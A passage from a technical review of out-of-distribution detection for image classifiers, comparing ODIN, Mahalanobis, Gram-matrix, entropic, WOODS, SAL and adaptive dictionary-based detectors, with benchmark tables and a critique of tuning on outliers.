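Hsu and colleagues also ran ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector without outlier examples. They chose $\varepsilon$ by the same rule, fixed ODIN's temperature at 1000, and gave every layer the same weight in the Mahalanobis score. The table compares these versions with ones that Lee and colleagues tuned separately on each outlier set. It gives FPR95 for a DenseNet, using resized TinyImageNet and LSUN images.

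| Training data | Outliers | ODIN, tuned | ODIN, untuned | Mahalanobis, tuned | Mahalanobis, untuned | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 29.4% | 64.7% | 17.5% | 56.7% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 57.4% | 40.6% | 13.4% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 58.8% | 36.0% | 8.6% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.8% | 51.3% | 9.2% | 9.4% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 7.6% | 48.1% | 5.0% | 9.1% | 4.2% |
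| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 3.8% | 40.8% | 2.8% | 8.3% | 2.4% |

In the first row, ODIN's FPR95 more than doubles without outliers to tune on, and the Mahalanobis detector's more than triples. Generalized ODIN avoids most of this increase, and in the other five rows it does better than both tuned detectors.

The comparison has a serious weakness because Hsu and colleagues trained their own networks but copied the tuned figures from the Mahalanobis paper, which used DenseNets trained by Lee and colleagues. In the second and third rows, untuned ODIN beats tuned ODIN by 17 and 23 points. Tuning on the right outliers should not do that much harm, so the networks must differ. The softmax baseline also differs between them. With CIFAR-100 and SVHN, its FPR95 is 81.1% on the network from Hsu and colleagues and 73.3% on the one from Lee and colleagues, so part of the increase in the first row probably comes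 from the network.

ODIN's results on CIFAR-10 are a clearer warning because the comparison with the baseline uses the same network. For a ResNet, untuned ODIN has a lower AUROC than plain softmax on all six sets of photographs. It averages 80% against softmax's 90%, and on SVHN it scores 64% against 88%. When the training data is CIFAR-100, untuned ODIN beats the baseline by 84% to 77%. The experiment doesn't show whether the fixed temperature or the shift causes the failure.

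*No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) rejects this way of choosing $\varepsilon$. It describes no principled way to choose $\varepsilon$ without outliers and sets it to zero for both ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. This prevents any harm from the shift, but also gives up the benefit it had for Generalized ODIN on CIFAR-100.

Macêdo and colleagues object that Hsu and colleagues used the same familiar images to choose $\varepsilon$ and to test the detector. With only six candidates and thousands of images, reusing the images can't have inflated the results much. Macêdo and colleagues also point out that Generalized ODIN can reduce classification accuracy, which fell from 77.0% to 75.9% for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100.

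### New classes and new styles

CIFAR networks and resized photographs are an easy test. Hsu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on DomainNet, a collection of larger images of 345 classes, each in several styles. They trained a ResNet on photographs of 173 classes and used the other classes and styles as outliers. They used no outliers to train or tune the detectors. The table gives AUROC.

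| Outliers | Softmax baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | 75.1% | 69.9% | 53.6% | 69.8% |
| Sketches of known classes | 75.5% | 80.7% | 59.5% | 84.5% |
| Sketches of new classes | 81.8% | 85.7% | 60.4% | 89.1% |
| Quick drawings of known classes | 78.8% | 96.4% | 67.4% | 96.9% |
| Quick drawings of new classes | 80.5% | 96.9% | 66.1% | 97.4% |

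All three detectors do worse than the softmax baseline on photographs of new classes. Generalized ODIN's advantage is in detecting that a picture is a drawing, which doesn't help a system that should accept sketches of known objects.

The Mahalanobis detector, which did well on CIFAR, is barely better than guessing in the first row. Hsu and colleagues tested it on DomainNet only with equal layer weights, so these results don't show how much tuning the weights would have helped.

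### The Gram-matrix detector

Generalized ODIN needs a specially trained network. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) presents a detector for ordinary pre-trained networks. The detector checks whether the activity inside the network is normal for the class the network predicts. If the network labels an image a dog, but the image's features occur together in ways they never did for training images labelled dog, the image is probably an outlier.

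A layer of a convolutional network contains several channels, each of which responds to one visual feature at every position in the image. Let $F_\ell$ be the table of activations at layer $\ell$, with one row per channel and one column per position. The Gram matrix multiplies the channels together in pairs and adds up the products over all positions:

$$G_\ell = F_\ell F_\ell^\top$$

Suppose a layer has two channels with activations (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3) at three positions. The Gram matrix entry for the pair is $1 \times 0 + 2 \times 1 + 0 \times 3 = 2$, and the entries for each channel with itself are 5 and 10. An entry for two different channels is high if both are strongly active at the same positions, so the matrix describes textures and patterns.

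Sastry and Oore also compute higher-order versions, which raise every activation to the power $p$ before multiplying and take the $p$-th root of the result. Higher powers give the strongest activations more influence. They use every power from 1 to 10.

The detector then works in four steps:

1. For each class, record the smallest and largest value of every entry over the training images that the network assigns to that class.
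2. For a new image, compare each entry with the range for its predicted class. An entry inside the range counts as zero. An entry outside counts as its distance from the nearest end of the range, divided by the absolute value at that end.
3. Add up these deviations within each layer, and divide the sum by the layer's average deviation on familiar validation images.
4. Add up the results over all layers, and flag the image if the total exceeds the 95th percentile for familiar images.

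If the entry for the two channels above was always between 4 and 8 for dogs, a new image classified as a dog with an entry of 2 deviates by $(4-2)/4 = 0.5$. The division in step 3 replaces the layer weights that the Mahalanobis detector learns from outliers. Without the division, layers with many channels would dominate the total.

Sastry and Oore used the networks that Lee and colleagues had published, so their comparison with tuned detectors is fairer than the one for Generalized ODIN. The table shows FPR95 for some of the pairs. ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector used samples of the same outliers for tuning.

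| Network and training data | Outliers | Softmax baseline | ODIN, tuned | Mahalanobis, tuned | Gram matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 33.4% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.8% | 13.8% | 9.2% | 3.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 73.3% | 29.4% | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.7% | 37.3% | 8.1% | 19.2% |
| ResNet, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 21.7% | 20.2% | 1.6% | 14.2% |
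| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 66.7% | 58.0% | 58.4% | 67.1% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 59.7% | 46.9% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

Sastry and Oore's main comparison covers 24 pairs of a network and an outlier set. They report that their detector was the best in 15 pairs, about level with the best in 6, and second in 3. Although it had seen none of these outliers, it usually matched or beat a detector tuned on them.

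But 18 of the 24 pairs use resized photographs, and a texture-based detector is well suited to detecting the artefacts that resizing left. In the other six pairs, which use SVHN and CIFAR-10 as outliers, the Gram-matrix detector and the tuned Mahalanobis detector each win three.

Sastry and Oore acknowledge that their method also fails on near outliers. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images as the outliers, the method's AUROC is 79%, compared with 86% for the softmax baseline. Near outliers share most of their textures with in-distribution images, so their values mostly fall inside the recorded ranges.

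In the OpenOOD benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found much worse results, even for far outliers. The detector's AUROC was 59% on near outliers and 72% on far ones for CIFAR-10, and 62% and 80% for ImageNet. These figures are 6 to 29 points below the softmax baseline. The far sets for CIFAR-10 include SVHN, on which Sastry and Oore had reported 99%, so easier outliers can't explain the whole difference. The benchmark used a different ResNet, and its implementation of the detector may also differ.

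### Entropic detection

Macêdo and colleagues change the training loss so that a simple score works better. Their network learns one point, called a prototype, for each class. If $r_j(x)$ is the distance from an image's activations to the prototype of class $j$, the loss for an image of class $k$ is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(-a\, r_k(x))}{\sum_j \exp(-a\, r_j(x))}$$

The constant $a$ is 10 during training. Once training ends, they remove it, which is the same as setting it to 1.

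Suppose an image's distances to three prototypes are 1.0, 1.5 and 1.6. With $a = 10$, the nearest class gets 99% of the probability, so the training loss is close to zero and training does little to push the distances further apart. With $a = 1$, the same distances give 46%, 28% and 25%. The predicted class is the same, but the probabilities are more even. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 100%, and Macêdo and colleagues blame the resulting overconfidence for poor detection. They appeal to the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the least committed distribution that fits what one knows.

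Their score is the negative entropy of the probabilities after removing $a$:

$$s(x) = \sum_i p_i(x) \log p_i(x)$$

The negative entropy score is lowest when all the classes are equally likely and, unlike the maximum probability, depends on every class. (The formula in the longer version of the paper has the opposite sign, but the text describes the score as negative entropy.) The image above scores −1.06. An outlier with distances of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.1 would score −1.10, almost the minimum for three classes.

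For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the new loss and score lower FPR95 from 68% to 23% on SVHN and from 44% to 12% on TinyImageNet. With ordinary training, the entropy score only lowers FPR95 on SVHN to 67%, so most of the improvement comes from the loss. Classification accuracy changes by at most 0.2 points, and the detector runs as fast as the classifier alone. Macêdo and colleagues estimate that shifting the pixels makes ODIN, Generalized ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector about four times slower on a GPU and ten times slower on a CPU.

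The improvement is much smaller for CIFAR-100 with SVHN as the outliers, where FPR95 falls from 79% to 77%. Generalized ODIN reached 23% on that pair with its own DenseNet. Macêdo and colleagues exclude Generalized ODIN from their detection comparison because it lowers classification accuracy, but a designer willing to lose a percentage point of accuracy might prefer it.

### Settings inherited from earlier benchmarks

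A designer can use any of these detectors without collecting outliers, but their inventors had seen results on outliers. The temperature of 1000 in untuned ODIN is the clearest case. Hsu and colleagues took it from the original ODIN paper's search on outliers, which also gave a temperature of 1 for 20 held-out CIFAR-100 classes. Untuned ODIN failed on DomainNet with the same kind of outlier, new classes in a familiar style, although the shift may have contributed.

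*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that later researchers concluded ODIN's high temperature works by undoing the softmax and recovering information in the logits. This led them to scores with no temperature to set, such as the largest logit.

Choosing a design by its results on outliers can also take the place of tuning. Hsu and colleagues chose the cosine version of Generalized ODIN to represent their method because it was the most robust in tests on eight outlier sets. Sastry and Oore compared 12 designs for their detector, varying which entries of the Gram matrix to use, whether to measure deviations from the range or from the mean, and whether to normalise the layers. Averaged over the outlier sets, excluding the near ones, FPR95 ranged from 4% to 23% across the designs, and the design they recommend has the lowest average. In effect, they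 tuned on outliers, with the design as the setting and the benchmark as the tuning set.

Another design does better on some other outliers. For the ResNet trained on SVHN, with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, measuring deviations from the mean gives an FPR95 of 5%, compared with 15% for the recommended design. For the DenseNet, the figures are 6% and 20%.

The constant $a$ in the entropic loss is a harder case. Macêdo and colleagues trained networks with $a$ at 1, 3 and 10, and chose 10 because it brought the average entropy close to its maximum. A designer can check this with in-distribution images alone. But the evidence that high entropy helps detection comes from results on outliers, which they plotted beside the entropies. They also report that detection hardly changes when $a$ is above 10, so the exact value matters little.

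Detection results also influenced smaller decisions. The prototypes all start at zero because standard starting values made detection results fluctuate, and cosine similarity was rejected partly because it detected outliers poorly or inconsistently when combined with $a$.

This dependence is weaker than tuning a detector on each test set. A design that works on many outlier sets and several networks is less likely than a perturbation size chosen for cropped LSUN to fit the peculiarities of one collection. The user also doesn't have to find outliers. But the benchmarks that guided a design are a weak test of it, and the Gram-matrix detector's results did not hold up in OpenOOD.

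### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Choosing every setting from in-distribution data alone is still unusual. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* tunes its detectors on a separate outlier set, as Kim and colleagues do.

*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) chooses training settings, such as the learning rate, by classification accuracy on in-distribution images. For two of the training methods, it then uses AUROC on outlier validation images to choose between maximum softmax probability and entropy as the score. Accuracy can't distinguish between these scores because neither changes the predicted class.

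A setting that appears to come from familiar data alone may have been chosen partly by testing on outliers. *Catalyst* (2026) sets its clipping level at a percentile of familiar activations, as ReAct does, but selects the percentile using familiar images with added Gaussian noise as outliers. For CIFAR networks, the percentile is 60 for one of the detector's three statistics and 95 for the other two. For the default version on ImageNet, it is 75. Similarly, LogitGap's rule of using a fifth of the logits reflects tests on outliers in which Liang, Hou and colleagues found that the best number was 19 for 100 classes and 195 for 1,000.

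*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) measures how much a detector gains when its designer picks a constant on outlier validation data. The experiment splits every outlier set into two halves, one for choosing the constant and one for testing. It picks the constant from 26 values using one designated outlier set, then tests it on all the sets. The constant is therefore fitted to the same source as the test images for one of the five ImageNet outlier sets and one of the six CIFAR-100 sets. It has to transfer to the others. Reporting results for the designated set separately from the rest matters because pooling can hide the difference between them, and SSB-hard alone supplies 56% of the ImageNet outliers in this experiment.

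The most direct recent attempts to do without outliers are methods for choosing network layers. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) combines information from several layers of CLIP and selects the combination by its entropy, without outlier labels, on the assumption that low entropy indicates good detection. The paper tests this assumption on iNaturalist, Textures and two collections of scenes, and finds that combinations with lower entropy tend to have lower FPR95. The relationship is stronger for combinations with fewer layers, so a designer also has to limit the number of layers. The evidence for the rule again comes from tests on outliers, although applying it to a new model doesn't require any.

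*Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) applies a similar idea to two medical models that match images with text. Starting from the final layer, it adds layers in the order given by an entropy criterion and measures AUROC on a set of near outliers. Detection keeps improving as layers are added for UniMedCLIP, but eventually gets worse for BioMedCLIP. The entropy criterion ranks the layers, but the best number of layers differs between the models, and finding that difference required outliers.

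## Learning from inputs collected after deployment

A designer can avoid guessing which outliers will arrive by waiting for them. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, argue that a system in use collects inputs almost for free, and that these often match later outliers better than a dataset gathered in advance. The drawback is that they arrive unlabelled, mixed with familiar inputs. Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe this traffic as a mixture,

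$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of outliers. The designer knows neither $\pi$ nor which inputs are the outliers, but does have labelled training data to compare the traffic with.

### Rare outliers and false alarms

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 1% of them are outliers. A detector flags 80% of the outliers and 5% of the familiar inputs. It therefore flags 80 outliers and 495 familiar inputs, so only about 14% of the flagged inputs are outliers. A designer who used the flagged inputs as outlier examples would mostly be tuning the detector to reject familiar inputs.

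People could label the flagged inputs, as Bendale and Boult suggest, but they would have to check 575 inputs to find 80 outliers. They would also never see the 20 outliers that the detector missed, which would be the most useful for improving it. If 10% of the inputs were outliers, the same detector would produce 800 true flags and 450 false ones.

### WOODS

A detector can learn from the traffic without anyone labelling it. Let $F$ be the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags, and $M$ the share of outliers that it misses. The share of the traffic it accepts is

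$$\pi M + (1-\pi)(1-F)$$

If $F$ is fixed, this total depends only on $M$, so the detector that flags the most traffic also misses the fewest outliers. Katz-Samuels and colleagues built a training method called WOODS on this principle. It looks for network weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \Pr_{x \sim P_{\text{wild}}}[\text{accept } x] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{x \sim P_{\text{in}}}[\text{flag } x] \le \alpha \;\text{ and }\; \text{classification error} \le \tau$$

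The first limit prevents the network from flagging every input, and the second keeps it accurate as a classifier. In the experiments, $\alpha$ is 5% and the second limit is twice the original classifier's loss. Training needs quantities that change smoothly with the weights, so WOODS replaces the count of accepted inputs with a smooth function of the energy score. It adds a penalty when the network exceeds a limit, and raises the penalty if the network still exceeds that limit after a pass through the data.

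Katz-Samuels and colleagues simulated traffic by mixing CIFAR-100 images with 10% outliers from one dataset, then tested their network on other images from that dataset. Its FPR95 averaged 11.5% over five outlier datasets, compared with 18.9% for Outlier Exposure, which treated the whole mixture as outliers, and 59.6% for Mahalanobis, the best detector that did not use the mixture.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, the error on outliers exceeds the best achievable error by at most a multiple of

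$$\frac{\epsilon_n + \epsilon_m}{\pi}$$

where $\epsilon_n$ and $\epsilon_m$ are sampling errors that shrink as the designer collects more familiar inputs and more traffic. Dividing by $\pi$ makes these errors ten times as costly at 1% outliers as at 10%. In the example above, raising the detection rate from 80% to 90% adds only ten flags to the 575. Chance alone changes the number of false flags by about 22 (one standard deviation) from one batch of 10,000 inputs to the next.

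In the experiments too, WOODS did worse when outliers were a smaller share of the mixture. With the 300,000 random images as the source of outliers, its FPR95 on held-out images from that collection rose from 45% when outliers were half the mixture to 56% when they were a tenth and 62% when they were a twentieth. Outlier Exposure had an FPR95 of 75% at a twentieth. Neither experiment included a share below a twentieth.

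### SAL

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, first try to pick the outliers out of the mixture. Their method, SAL (Separate And Learn), uses gradients, which here list how fast the classifier's loss changes with each weight. It has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled familiar data, and compute its average gradient on that data.
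2. Compute the gradient for each input in the mixture, treating the predicted class as correct, and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which these differences are largest overall. An input's filtering score is the square of its difference along $v$.
4. Keep the inputs whose filtering score is above a threshold that about 95% of familiar inputs stay below. These are the candidate outliers.
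5. Train a second classifier to separate the familiar data from the candidates.

If the model has only two weights, a familiar input might differ from the average by (0.1, 0.2) and an outlier by (2, 0.3). If $v$ is (1, 0), their filtering scores are 0.01 and 4.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment with 10% outliers, SAL had an average FPR95 of 1.9%, compared with 7.8% for a version of WOODS that has a separate detection network. SAL achieves this even though many of its candidate outliers are familiar images. When pictures of textures made up 5% of the mixture, the filter missed 37% of them and wrongly kept 3.1% of the familiar images, so from 10,000 inputs it would keep 315 outliers and about 295 familiar images. The second classifier still reached an FPR95 of 5.8%, almost the same as with larger shares of outliers. Du and colleagues did not test a share as low as 1%, but with the same error rates,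 the filter would keep 63 outliers and about 307 familiar images from 10,000 inputs.

They prove that both filtering errors are small, with a probability of at least 90%, if the loss is smooth, the classifier fits the familiar data well, both datasets are large relative to the number of weights, and the mixture's average gradient differs enough from that of the familiar data. If the best possible classification loss is close to zero, a gradient difference of about $\sqrt{\pi}$ is enough to remove the main term in the bound on missed outliers. This bound loosens as outliers become very rare.

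The last condition is harder to meet when outliers are rare. The mixture's average gradient differs from the familiar one by only $\pi$ times as much as the outliers' average gradient does. The outliers' average gradient must therefore differ from the familiar one by about $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, which is 3.2 when outliers make up 10% of the traffic and 10 when they make up 1%. Du and colleagues report that textures easily meet the condition when they make up 5% or more of the traffic.

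Another theorem bounds the second classifier's error on outliers from the same distribution as those in the mixture, but not on outliers from other distributions.

### How WOODS and SAL were tuned

WOODS learns from unlabelled traffic, but Katz-Samuels and colleagues used clean, labelled outliers to choose its settings. They tried two rates for raising the penalties and three learning rates for updating the limits' multipliers. They compared these settings on validation data that included outliers from the same collection as those in the unlabelled mixture. In the main experiment, the test outliers also came from that collection, which gave WOODS the same advantage that ODIN had in its original tests.

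Setting SAL's filtering threshold requires only familiar data. In their training details, Du and colleagues list a weight of 10 for the second classifier's loss and a learning rate of 0.001, without explaining how they chose these values. They tested filters with one to six directions on labelled texture images, and the one-direction filter, which they use, had the lowest FPR95.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe a way to tune a detector without a clean set of outliers. The designer sets aside some of the deployment traffic and picks the setting that flags the most of this traffic while flagging at most 5% of familiar inputs. This works for any detector, so a designer could use it to choose ODIN's temperature or ReAct's clipping level. They give a theoretical guarantee for the method but no experiments.

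The method would struggle if only 1% of inputs were outliers. A setting that detects 80% of them produces only 20 more flags per 10,000 inputs than one that detects 60%. The designer would need nearly 50,000 inputs for this difference to reach twice the usual chance variation in false flags. A setting that actually flags 5.2% of familiar inputs instead of 5% also adds about 20 flags per 10,000 inputs, so the designer could pick it merely because it produces more false flags.

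### When the next outliers are different

Katz-Samuels and colleagues also used the five outlier datasets from the main experiment to test networks trained with the random images. The table shows FPR95 for CIFAR-100 when outliers make up 10% of the traffic.

| Test outliers | Energy, without traffic | WOODS, same outliers in the traffic | WOODS, random images in the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 85.8% | 0.5% | 71.7% |
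| LSUN, resized | 79.5% | 0.4% | 59.3% |
| LSUN, cropped | 35.3% | 0.9% | 15.0% |
| Textures | 79.4% | 17.9% | 61.4% |
| Places | 80.6% | 37.9% | 64.2% |

Training a detector on outliers unlike those it sees after deployment still helps, but loses most of the improvement that matching outliers would give. A detector trained on images of house numbers would miss almost none of them, while one trained only on random photographs would miss 72%.

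SAL has the same weakness. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, Du and colleagues put cropped TinyImageNet images in the mixture and tested on resized images from the same collection, and FPR95 was 43%. The loss was smaller with CIFAR-10, where SAL's average FPR95 on the five datasets in the table was 0.7% when the mixture contained the test outliers and 7.5% when it contained the random images. Wang, Vaze and Han found that the random images lie close to the usual test outliers for CIFAR-10, which may explain the smaller loss.

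The traffic in these experiments was also artificial. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which compares detectors for plant-disease images, calls WOODS's assumption about its data the most realistic of any method it covers. But the mixture it uses consists of held-out plant images and pictures from ImageNet-O. Real traffic may contain several kinds of outlier at once, and the kinds may change from month to month.

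These methods cannot learn until some outliers have arrived. If 1% of inputs are outliers, it takes about 10,000 inputs to collect the first hundred. Meanwhile, the designer needs another detector, with settings chosen in one of the ways described earlier. The delay matters most where a single missed outlier can do serious harm.

### Detectors that update themselves in use

WOODS and SAL retrain a network on a collected batch of traffic. Test-time adaptation responds sooner by updating the detector as inputs arrive. *AUTO* (2023), an early method of this kind, argues that adjusting a model at test time is more efficient than trying to predict the unknowns during training.

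The detector in *OODD* (2025) keeps a dictionary of features from the inputs that look most like outliers. It scores a new input by its similarity to familiar features and to those in the dictionary. The dictionary starts empty, which usually makes little difference but can make early scores very unstable. One remedy is to start it with a few outliers, either from the distribution the detector will encounter or from a different one, but this brings back the problem of collecting outliers in advance.

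*PROTON* (2026), a detector for medical models that match images with text, stores examples of each familiar class instead. It adds an input only if the model assigns that input to a class with high enough probability. Until every class has five examples, it uses a fixed score. The designer still has to choose how high the probability must be, and the detector can store an outlier that the model confidently misclassifies.

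A detector that learns from its own decisions can also reinforce its mistakes. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) tested this on 96 combinations of models and datasets, covering images, text and documents. One of the detectors kept a dictionary of presumed outliers, like OODD's, and added a fixed fraction of each batch to it. At 10%, a batch of 64 inputs adds seven entries even when it contains no outliers. When outliers arrived in bursts and made up 1% of the traffic, over 90% of the dictionary soon consisted of familiar inputs. AUROC fell in all 96 cases, by as much as 41 points. Across bursty traffic with up to 10% outliers, the average loss was 16 points, or 11 when the test was repeated with new random seeds.

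Balachandran found that the share of familiar inputs among new entries rises in a straight line with their share $\rho$ of the dictionary, roughly as

$$0.05 + 0.947\rho$$

If half the dictionary is familiar, about 52% of the new entries are familiar, so the dictionary gets worse. With these rounded numbers, it stops getting worse only when $\rho$ reaches 94%.

The fraction added from each batch is a hyperparameter. In a smaller test, raising it from 5% to 50% increased the average AUROC loss from 8 to 37 points. These results come from Balachandran's version of the dictionary, running on stored features, so the published OODD detector may behave differently.

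Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, compares each candidate with a fixed reserve of familiar inputs and never with the dictionary, so earlier mistakes can't make later ones more likely. In the main experiments, familiar inputs made up at most 11% of WARDEN's dictionary. Balachandran set both WARDEN's admission level and its target false-alarm rate to 10%, and used labelled test streams to check that other values led to the same conclusions.

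WARDEN keeps the dictionary clean, but the dictionary doesn't improve detection. With the same allowance for false alarms, WARDEN's detection rate for outliers was typically 11 percentage points lower than that of the original score alone. WARDEN ranks inputs by the original score, so its AUROC equals the unadapted detector's.

### Changed familiar inputs and hostile traffic

Familiar inputs can change after deployment too, for example when a hospital replaces a scanner. WOODS and SAL assume that the familiar part of the traffic matches the training data, so they might learn to flag every image from the new scanner.

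Balachandran proves that unlabelled traffic can't always distinguish such a change from the arrival of outliers. Suppose a threshold is meant to flag 10% of familiar inputs, but 1,900 of 10,000 new inputs cross it. All 10,000 may be familiar inputs that have changed, so that 19% of them now look unusual. Or 9,000 may be unchanged familiar inputs, of which 900 look unusual as expected, and the other 1,000 may be outliers that look exactly like those 900. The scores are the same in both cases. A designer who wants at most 10% false alarms in the first case can flag only 1,000 of the 1,900 inputs, and in the second case this catches only 53% of the outliers. Only labels or a further assumption about the outliers can remove this limit.

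Outliers can also change while the detector is learning. *TINS* (2026), which learns text descriptions of outliers from test images, warns that descriptions learned from earlier images may become less relevant. It therefore keeps some of the descriptions it has replaced in a buffer and chooses partly at random which ones to use, so the active set doesn't become too narrow.

An attacker could exploit the way these methods learn. SAL's filter, for instance, scores inputs along the direction in which their gradients differ most from the average. Suppose an attacker sends 500 conspicuous outliers whose gradients differ from the average by (5, 0), to hide 20 others whose gradients differ by (0, 4). The sum of squares is 12,500 along the first axis and 320 along the second, so the filter uses the first axis and gives the 20 hidden outliers a score of zero. Using a separate direction for each predicted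 class, as Du and colleagues also propose, would make this harder, because the attacker would need both groups to receive the same predicted class.

WARDEN's limit on familiar inputs entering the dictionary holds even if an attacker chooses every outlier, as long as the genuine familiar inputs still match the reserve. In Balachandran's test, outliers that imitated unusual familiar inputs did not raise the false-alarm rate or contaminate the dictionary, but the detector caught fewer of them as the imitation improved. Balachandran did not test attacks that use gradients to alter the original images or text.
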